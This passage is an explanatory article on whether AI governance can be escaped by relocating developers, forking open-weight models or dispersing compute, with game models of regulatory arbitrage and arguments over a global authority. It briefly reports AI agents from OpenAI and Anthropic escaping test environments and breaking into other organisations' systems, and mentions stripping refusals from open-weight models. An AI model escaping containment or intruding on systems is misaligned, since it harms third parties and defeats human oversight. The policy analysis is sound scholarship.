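# Can central control of AI development be escaped by moving, copying or dispersing it?

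## Central control of AI development and the ways out of it

Central control of AI development is the proposal that one authority should limit the most dangerous AI work and enforce those limits across many countries. The authority could be an international body with its own inspectors, or an agreement among states that each carries out at home. Supporters want one mainly because they expect some future systems to endanger people everywhere, no matter who builds them or where.

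Critics reply that developers would escape central control. A company could move to a country with looser rules. Programmers could build on a copy of an already released model. A developer could spread its computers over so many small sites that no inspector would notice them.

If the critics are right that escape is easy, limits will bind only the developers who choose to obey, and the most advanced work will move to people the authority cannot see. If escape is hard, governments still have the option of central control, which they may want later. But they could lose that option by waiting. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that some developments that would defeat control, such as the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse.

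### What frontier development requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, divide the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. Developers also need electricity, money and skilled people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The money is mostly private. Bernabei and colleagues count 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning breakthroughs of 2022 as led by industry, so a regulator will usually be dealing with a company that has investors and customers.

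Training one frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains why developers prefer to keep them together. The chips exchange results throughout training, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more in a modern data centre. Technicians can maintain everything on one site, and training tolerates chip failures better when the chips share memory. These data centres use so much power and land that satellite images and grid data reveal them.

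Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, can run and alter it. The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. No one knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy of a model is gone. A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous model therefore has a strong reason to act before or during training, while the work still needs a large, visible cluster of chips.

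Compute can also be measured. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and engineers estimate the total for a training run with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the formula gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. Chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms, and a handful of factories make virtually all the advanced ones.

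Barnett, Rahman, and Scher and colleagues all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Researchers there want an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Because they favor a halt, their estimates of how well a treaty would hold deserve more caution than their admissions that a limit could fail.

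### Limits in force and limits on paper

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies. The best-known thresholds span four orders of magnitude, and they differ even more in what they require of developers.

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | In force |
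| EU AI Act, top tier | 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed, not yet in effect |
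| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training runs and security | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring of the training run | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | None: the treaty would ban the run | Proposal |
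| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and operation only in monitored facilities | Proposal |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Most of the duties in the table come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

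None of the laws in the table forbids a developer to train a model of any size. They require documents, tests and reports. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. The fact that a company stays put under such laws, or merely complains about them, is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under a ban.

The thresholds also cover few models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, whose figures CSIS uses, had estimated that three models exceeded 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen fell between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch estimates that even GPT-5 used only 6.6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. Many developers don't disclose their figures, so the true counts are probably higher.

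The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is much stricter. Its ban starts at one hundredth of California's threshold, so it would have prohibited training two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The cluster rule measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the big laboratories. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system and enforce it through inspections, chip tracking and sanctions.

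Any such threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set their threshold low. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter Californian bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting its AI Office place a model in the top tier even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

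### Three exits

Relocation means moving a company, its staff, its chips or its legal seat to a place with looser rules. Barnett considers a regime in which officials track AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. The interviews would lose their value if the researchers moved to a state that refuses to cooperate. Regulatory arbitrage is a milder variant, in which a company moves an activity to where the rules are loosest but still serves customers elsewhere. Legislators can respond with extraterritorial laws, which apply to conduct outside the territory of the state that made them. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to a developer who markets a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained.

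A fork is a separately developed version built from copied code or weights. For example, anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120B can alter it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and then publish the result. A threshold for large training runs doesn't cover this person, because somebody else did the large run, perhaps lawfully. The draft treaty's lower limit for further training would cover some forks, but removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that limit.

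Dispersal of compute means spreading the chips over many sites, each small enough to escape registration. Training across these sites is called distributed if one operator runs them all, and decentralised if many independent owners contribute machines over the internet. In both cases the connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, so each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before they pool the results. The makers of Covenant-72B, a model that Rahman uses to check estimates of what dispersal can achieve, compressed the data passing between machines about 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

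An evader can combine moving, copying and dispersing. A group might fork an open-weight model in a country outside the agreement and continue training it across scattered chips. Barnett points out that the more chips governments have lost track of, the more someone could link together.

### What the answer depends on

How well central control works depends partly on how many states it covers. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. In either case, developers outside the rule could continue without evading anything. A group of states with large markets has more leverage because it can bar companies that ignore its standards, but this doesn't affect developers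 who don't want to sell there. If nearly all states take part, developers can relocate only to the few holdouts, and what they can do there depends on how many chips those states have. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a small number of holdouts, but that enough untracked hardware inside them could make the whole regime infeasible.

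Who is trying to escape control matters as much. A company wants revenue, so it needs customers, banks and staff willing to live where it operates, and governments can put pressure on all of these. A non-state group may care about none of them but will rarely have the money for frontier training, so a fork is its most likely route. States are the hardest to control because they can put chips in military sites closed to inspectors, run classified research programmes, or stockpile hardware before a treaty takes effect. They would still have to recruit from a small pool of experts, and other governments might notice when well-known researchers disappear from public view.

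Evading central control can mean staying at the frontier or reaching a fixed dangerous capability later, and a way out that fails by one measure may succeed by the other. The compute that a given capability requires falls every year as methods improve. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 10^24 after ln(100)/ln(r) years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60, which imply waits of about 4.2 years and 13 months respectively. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes less effective over time even if nobody moves, copies or hides anything, which is why the draft treaty would restrict research into better methods as well as large training runs.

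The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A long lag keeps forks well behind the frontier, but it only delays their reaching any given level of danger. A two-year delay may mean failure for a company competing with lawful rivals, but it is only an inconvenience for a group that wants help making a biological weapon. The value of the delay depends on what governments and researchers do with the time.

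### International arrangements in December 2026

No global authority over AI exists. People have proposed one for several years, often calling it an "IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. Bernabei and colleagues described in 2024 how such a body might track chips and check what developers use them for. They also warned that setting it up could take years. Seven years passed between the first American proposals for international nuclear control in 1946 and the speech that opened serious talks, and states then took four more to negotiate the agency's statute and bring it into force.

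The United Nations has so far built forums. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. At the General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

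France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which began with six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by the following day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The list later grew to include Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government.

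Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, warnings to one another about serious incidents, and ways for developers to shut down their own models. They acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models but want to preserve the benefits of open release. They set no shared limit on risk or on training. Neither of the two states that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put in charge was an original signatory.

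On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked states to finish it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The nuclear agency took at least ten times as long, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Macron told the same summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call.

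The European Commission, which acts for the EU's 27 member states, is the closest thing to a working central authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff in July. The Commission's first large cases may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

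## Models of companies moving to escape regulation

A company that dislikes a European rule on AI can obey it, give up its European customers, or move the regulated work abroad while trying to keep those customers. Some models of AI regulation leave out the last option, including the simulation of users, developers and regulators in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), an omission the paper acknowledges. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) make relocation central to a game between governments and technology companies. They describe the options open to each side and the drawbacks of each option, without using equations.

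### A game in three steps

In the first step, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. It usually limits the rule to its own territory, where it has police, staff and information. Enforcing a law abroad costs more, and the government can deal with most harmful conduct at home.

In the second step, companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade. Evasion here means regulatory arbitrage, in which the company still hopes to supply customers in the country whose rule it avoids. Evasion is easier for some products than for others. Customs officers can seize cars at a port, so a carmaker gains little by moving its factory. Online services are much harder to stop, and gambling sites have long served customers in countries where online gambling is illegal.

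Google Books resembles AI more closely. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it defeated a copyright claim by arguing fair use, and also offered the service to Europeans. Only the scanning could have made Google liable under EU copyright law, and it took place outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues say Google "arguably" evaded liability this way. A developer could likewise train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

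In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its reach. American and European antitrust laws once covered only violations on home soil. As international cartels grew, authorities began to prosecute price-fixing agreements made anywhere if they raised prices at home. Similarly, after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in European data centres to the FBI, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they keep it.

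The two sides can repeat these steps until neither wants to change its decision. By then the government may have decided not to regulate, perhaps because policing evasion would cost more than the rule is worth. If it does regulate, all companies may comply, some may comply while others successfully evade the rule, or they may leave the market.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, even among companies that sell digital products, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws and so don't bother to move. This is plausible, but the article gives no count of cases, and threats to leave could also keep the number low, since nobody has to evade a rule that a government has dropped for fear that companies will leave. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development into places with minimal oversight, a line of argument that *Mutually Assured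 Deregulation* (2025) disputes. Lancieri and colleagues themselves say that technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor into his 2024 veto.

### What a company stands to lose

An invented example shows why the third step matters so much. Suppose a company makes a profit of 500 in its home market before paying either 100 to comply with a rule on training or 60 to move the training abroad. If it complies, it keeps 400. If it moves, it keeps 440 as long as the government tolerates this, but loses the 500 if the government shuts it out of the home market. If the company puts the chance of exclusion at p, moving is worth 440 − 500p on average, which is more than 400 only if p is below 8%.

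In general, a company that cares only about average profit moves if p < (C − M)/V, where p is the chance of losing the home market by moving, C is the cost of complying, M is the cost of moving and V is the profit from the home market. The limit on p is low in the example because the company would risk 500 to save 40. These figures are invented, and others would give very different limits.

| Change to the example | The company moves if it puts the chance of exclusion below |
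|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Exclusion comes with a fine of 300 | 5% |
| A host country pays half the cost of moving | 14% |
| The home market is worth 200, not 500 | 20% |
| The rule bans the company's best model, so that complying costs 450 | 78% |
| The same ban, and moving lets the company earn an extra 300 abroad | Any figure: it moves even if exclusion is certain |

The first four rows resemble the laws now in force, and the last two are closer to the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A large market can easily deter companies from avoiding paperwork, but it is a much weaker deterrent for a company that would lose most of its business by complying.

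The chance of exclusion also depends on what the rule covers. If it covers only training in the home country, a company that trains abroad breaks no law, and the government would have to pass a new one to exclude it. If the company puts the chance of that at 5%, moving is worth 415, so it moves.

Suppose instead that the rule covers every model sold in the home market, wherever the developer trained it. A company that moves and complies pays both costs and keeps 340, which is 60 less than if it had stayed. It could move and disobey, but officials would already have the power to exclude it, and they can see what it sells. At a 50% chance of exclusion, moving and disobeying is worth only 190.

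The EU regulates AI models at the point of sale. Under the AI Act, a developer who places a general-purpose model on the European market must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and the European Commission's *Recital 106* adds that this holds wherever the training took place. This may not close the route Google Books took, because a recital only explains a law and creates no duties by itself, and each copyright law applies only within its own territory. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls this mismatch between the AI Act and copyright law an "extraterritorial gap". Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, so companies may still have a reason to train outside the EU.

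Fines strengthen the deterrent, because the EU sets their ceiling by a company's worldwide turnover, and moving a training run to another country would not lower it. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that this ceiling exposes American companies to penalties far larger than their AI business in Europe would justify. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. A fine at the 3% ceiling for general-purpose models would come to about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue.

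A penalty deters only if companies expect officials to impose it, and the EU's duty to publish a summary of training data is an early test. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. In that time some companies published only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*. Five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more summaries had appeared. AIAL, which studies AI accountability, mostly graded them C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The prospect of penalties seems to have led companies to publish more summaries, though not very informative ones, and they could do this without moving anywhere.

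AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. This may be because most Chinese developers have little to lose in Europe. In Nagrath's figures, Chinese chatbots had 0.03% of European chatbot traffic, against more than 95% for American ones. Chinese developers may also expect the Commission not to act against them, and we can't tell from the missing summaries which explanation is right. The traffic figures also leave out Europeans who download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

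### Host countries and rival governments

Lancieri and colleagues then add the country that receives the company to their model. Companies share their gains from moving with this host country through jobs, exports and tax revenue, which gives it a reason to keep its rules light, while much of the harm falls on people elsewhere. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Ireland, for example, attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. As the companies hired more people at high salaries, Ireland had more reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives. In a summary of their work, Lancieri and colleagues go further and say that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to block enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

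Large countries can also host companies that move to escape regulation. According to the same summary, President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which removed several federal safety and transparency requirements for AI, may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. A company that moves there also gains a huge market and a government able to retaliate on its behalf.

The risk of retaliation helps explain why governments don't apply every law beyond their borders. If several governments apply their laws abroad at once, a company faces conflicting duties that it can't escape by moving. It must pay to understand each law, adapt its products and perhaps run separate regional versions. It also loses economies of scale.

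Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four global arrangements to follow:

- Multiple local regimes. Countries keep their own rules and tolerate some arbitrage, as they do in consumer protection, where sellers change warranties and disclosures from one market to the next.
- International harmonisation. Governments agree on common rules because clashes have become too expensive. Antitrust authorities took this path in merger review, through the OECD and the International Competition Network.
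- Unilateral imposition. Companies follow one large market's rule everywhere because a single product is cheaper. When the EU required USB-C charging sockets, Apple put them on its new iPhones worldwide.
- Fragmentation. Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and some companies leave. Google and Meta left China over its requirements.

A central authority over AI would be a strong form of harmonisation, and Lancieri and colleagues doubt it will happen. They forecast fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, mostly inside blocs of friendly countries, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security and won't let a rival write the rules. They say this would change if there were a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. The small-group declarations of 2026 and the American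 refusal to join an international scheme fit the forecast fairly well.

### When one market's rule spreads

If one jurisdiction could impose its rules beyond its borders, supporters of a central authority would get some of what they want without a treaty. People call this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU and the California effect when it comes from California. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto form, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure form, in which other governments copy the law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from a law's own extraterritorial reach, which leaves companies no choice.

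The legal scholar Anu Bradford named five conditions for the de facto form, and *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) applied them to possible Californian rules. The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The regulator must have the expertise and resources to enforce the rule. Voters and lawmakers must want strict standards. The target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that a company can't escape the rule by moving the target. Ships are an elastic target, because a shipowner can escape many rules by registering a ship in Panama or Liberia. Finally, the product must be hard to divide into a compliant version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

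Josephson put the chance of a California effect at about 80% for a rule on training data and about 20% for a rule on training compute. Developers who train on text from the whole internet can't reliably find and remove what Californians wrote, wherever they train. If a compute rule applied only to models trained in California, developers could train in a Nevada data centre instead, so Josephson would apply it to any model entering the state. Even then, a developer could save a copy of the model partway through training, before it reached the threshold, and sell that weaker copy in California and the finished model everywhere else.

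The estimate was also low because of a lack of public interest. In 2022 Josephson could find no serious discussion of regulating models by size, but California and New York have since adopted compute thresholds, so this reason is out of date. The partly trained copy is still a good objection, and it matters most for a ban. A company can publish one safety framework for all its customers at little extra cost, but if a large market banned models above a certain size, the company would have a strong reason to offer a smaller model there and keep training larger ones for other markets.

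Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a company is more likely to sell the compliant version of a product everywhere if a second version would have to diverge early in development, because the company would then have to do more of the work twice. They expected this to happen with some of the products that the draft AI Act called high-risk, such as medical devices, and thought that developers of general-purpose models might also follow some of the requirements worldwide.

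The evidence since then is mixed. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, 53% of those frameworks cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying the three shares gives about 3% of the sample, or roughly 96 companies, that were based outside the EU and cited the Act. Some of them must obey it because they have European users, and citing a law is easier than changing a product to comply with it.

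OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have accepted at least parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Foundation, using the same data, attributes to the prospect of continued access to the European market. Meta and Apple, however, held back new AI models from Europe, and The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* mentions companies that redesigned only the services they offer Europeans. The EU has also postponed some of the Act's rules, and World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* argues that lobbying by large technology companies and American trade demands contributed to the delay. On this record, European rules on disclosure and testing can influence foreign developers, but there is little sign that a limit on training would spread the same way.

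### Where the models stop

All these models assume that the developer wants customers. If it doesn't, V is zero and it loses nothing by being excluded. With the invented figures above, such a developer would save 40 by moving, however certain it was of losing the home market. A military laboratory fits this description, and so does a company that keeps its best model to itself and sells the medicines or software the model designs. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A rule meant to stop dangerous capabilities would therefore have to cover training as well as selling, and the authority would need a way to enforce it where the training happens.

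Restricting market access also has little effect on a state that shelters a developer for its own purposes. The state can refuse to seize chips or arrest anyone, and it may not mind the loss of foreign customers, though other governments could threaten its wider trade. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to spread their activities across countries as offshore finance does. He imagines a company in Bermuda that licenses an algorithm from Ireland, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends its profits to Guernsey. He also argues that if owners can escape regulation of something as large and easy to track as a ship, software should be even harder to control.

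The comparison works better for small models than for frontier training. Panama needs only a registry to attract ships, but a haven for frontier developers would need the chips and electricity for training. Nussbaum noted that the most capable systems then belonged to large companies with much to lose, and he worried mainly that smaller, cheaper systems would follow.

In the game, the first government also has no way to stop a company from leaving, although real states can restrict chip exports or block the sale of a company to foreigners. The game also allows that a government might reasonably accept partial evasion. That makes sense for online gambling, because each site that escapes the rules adds only a little harm. But if a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, deterring nine developers out of ten would not be enough.

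## The case for a common authority and the case against

Supporters of a common authority usually argue in four steps:

1. Some future AI systems could do severe harm across the world, wherever someone builds them.
2. One careless or malicious developer would be enough to cause that harm.
3. A state that restrains its own developers falls behind its rivals, so it won't do this alone.
4. States must therefore set limits together and check that the others keep them.

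This is a weakest-link argument, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. It gained supporters in 2026. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) lists several of that year's appeals for a slowdown, including one from the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build a mechanism for a possible pause.

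Lawyers have taken up the argument too. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think warnings from the heads of technology companies make international efforts to regulate AI urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit limits on frontier development.

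### Worldwide harm from anywhere

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know this when they began to study nuclear reactions. If bombs had been easy to make, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

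Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will at some point produce a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless states first acquire much stronger powers of policing and international control. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he lists AI as only one of several technologies that might fit it, so the first step of the argument needs evidence about AI itself.

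Some critics think this evidence is missing. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller traces the fear of artificial general intelligence (AI as versatile as a human mind) to three connected fallacies.

The break-ins of 2026 weaken the sceptics' case a little, because they show that an accident in one laboratory can harm people elsewhere who had no say in the work. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. August notes that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. But the damage was far below Bostrom's threshold, and we can't infer from it how bad a later accident might be.

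### What an authority would govern

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects more broadly in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" doesn't name something governments could regulate. In his view the word refers to a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. He argues that every problem people blame on AI arose earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed, so nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general. He concludes that many proposals to govern AI either can't work or need an extraordinary centralisation of power. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly doubts that an international agency could ever work in enough detail to deal with AI inside everyday communications.

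This is a good objection to a single body that would handle bias, fraud, copyright and weapons. It is weaker against a limit on frontier training, because an inspector can count chips without defining AI. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips more easily than access to data or algorithms. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) compares this to nuclear policy, which spread peaceful nuclear energy but slowed the spread of weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. This reply to the objection fails if small training runs can produce the same dangerous capabilities.

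Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds will fail. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, but raising it to spare them would exempt capable models. By Ball's figures, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion weights when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and 18 months later models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks. A limit on training compute also misses the gains that OpenAI's o1 models get from spending more time reasoning about a question. Evaders can use a published threshold to work out how small to make each piece of a divided training run, though slow connections between sites make such runs harder to carry out.

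Ball fears something like the "War on Drugs", in which governments drive much of AI development underground and end up with less control than before. But he accepts thresholds as a reasonable temporary way to identify the few companies training the largest models. His objections are therefore stronger against a permanent limit than against one meant to last a few years. Supporters of strict limits could also accept his evidence about small models and conclude that the threshold should be lower, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

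### How many developers it takes

Bostrom distinguishes technologies that almost anyone could use to cause mass destruction, such as the easy bomb, from those that only powerful states can use but that give them strong reasons to do so. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would carry out an attack with the first kind whatever the punishment. The police would therefore have to stop each attack before it happened, and a single state that refused to do this could endanger everyone. For the hardest cases, he describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones.

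If only a few states have the means to cause the disaster, a treaty among them could prevent it without watching every citizen. Frontier AI is closer to this case as long as training needs tens of thousands of chips. An open-weight model that helped a novice make a lethal virus would be closer to the easy bomb.

The number of attackers or failures a disaster would take also matters, and nobody knows it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only about 5 to 10%. Suppose that 1,000 such people exist and that the number needed for a disaster is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Stopping half of them prevents the disaster only if it takes more than 500. The chance of that is log(2)/log(1,000), or 10%. If the range and the number of people both extend to a million, the chance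 is 5%. Stopping 99% of them would remove 67% of the risk with 1,000 people but only 33% with a million.

Some supporters of a halt think one developer would be enough to cause a disaster. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, assumes that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once, anywhere. It would require the states that signed to assist reasonable measures to prevent one, or at least not impede them.

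### Resilience and adaptation

If a society can absorb an attack, one malicious person may no longer be able to devastate it. Some critics therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists what nuclear non-proliferation has required, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear weapons at least depend on enriched uranium, a scarce material that governments can control. Advanced chips may be a similar bottleneck for training large models, but not for running copies of them.

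In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of any given capability falls over time, she argues, which makes it harder to contain. She compares this to a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium, until officials have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Non-proliferation would become both more invasive and less effective.

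Toner would use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it, and calls this time an adaptation buffer. Governments could help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity, check who orders synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Developers could lengthen the buffer by testing early whether their models help people make biological weapons and keeping the most capable models closed for months or years. Toner supports such limited delays and objects only to a policy of preventing misuse by denying access indefinitely.

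Other writers also expect defence to matter more as AI spreads. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* compares future protection against misuse to cybersecurity and fraud prevention. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. They recommend adaptation alongside control.

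Toner admits the most serious limits of adaptation. If AI creates several new threats within a few years, societies may not have time to prepare for each. Toner also excludes from the argument the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Many supporters of a halt worry most about this danger.

Some resilience measures also need common rules. If most countries check orders for synthetic DNA, an attacker can look for a supplier in one that doesn't. Such rules would perhaps be less intrusive than a ban on training.

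### Whether rivals can restrain themselves

The third step of the argument depends on what each state expects its rival to do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds alone takes 2 from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building no matter what the other does, so both build and both lose 1.

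Now suppose the technology might also cause a worldwide disaster. Each state counts this as an expected loss of 3 (the chance of disaster multiplied by the damage), whether one state builds or both do. The table gives one state's result for each choice.

| The state's choice | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, with no danger of disaster | 0 | −2 |
| Build, with no danger of disaster | 1 | −1 |
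| Refrain, with an expected loss of 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Build, with an expected loss of 3 | −2 | −4 |

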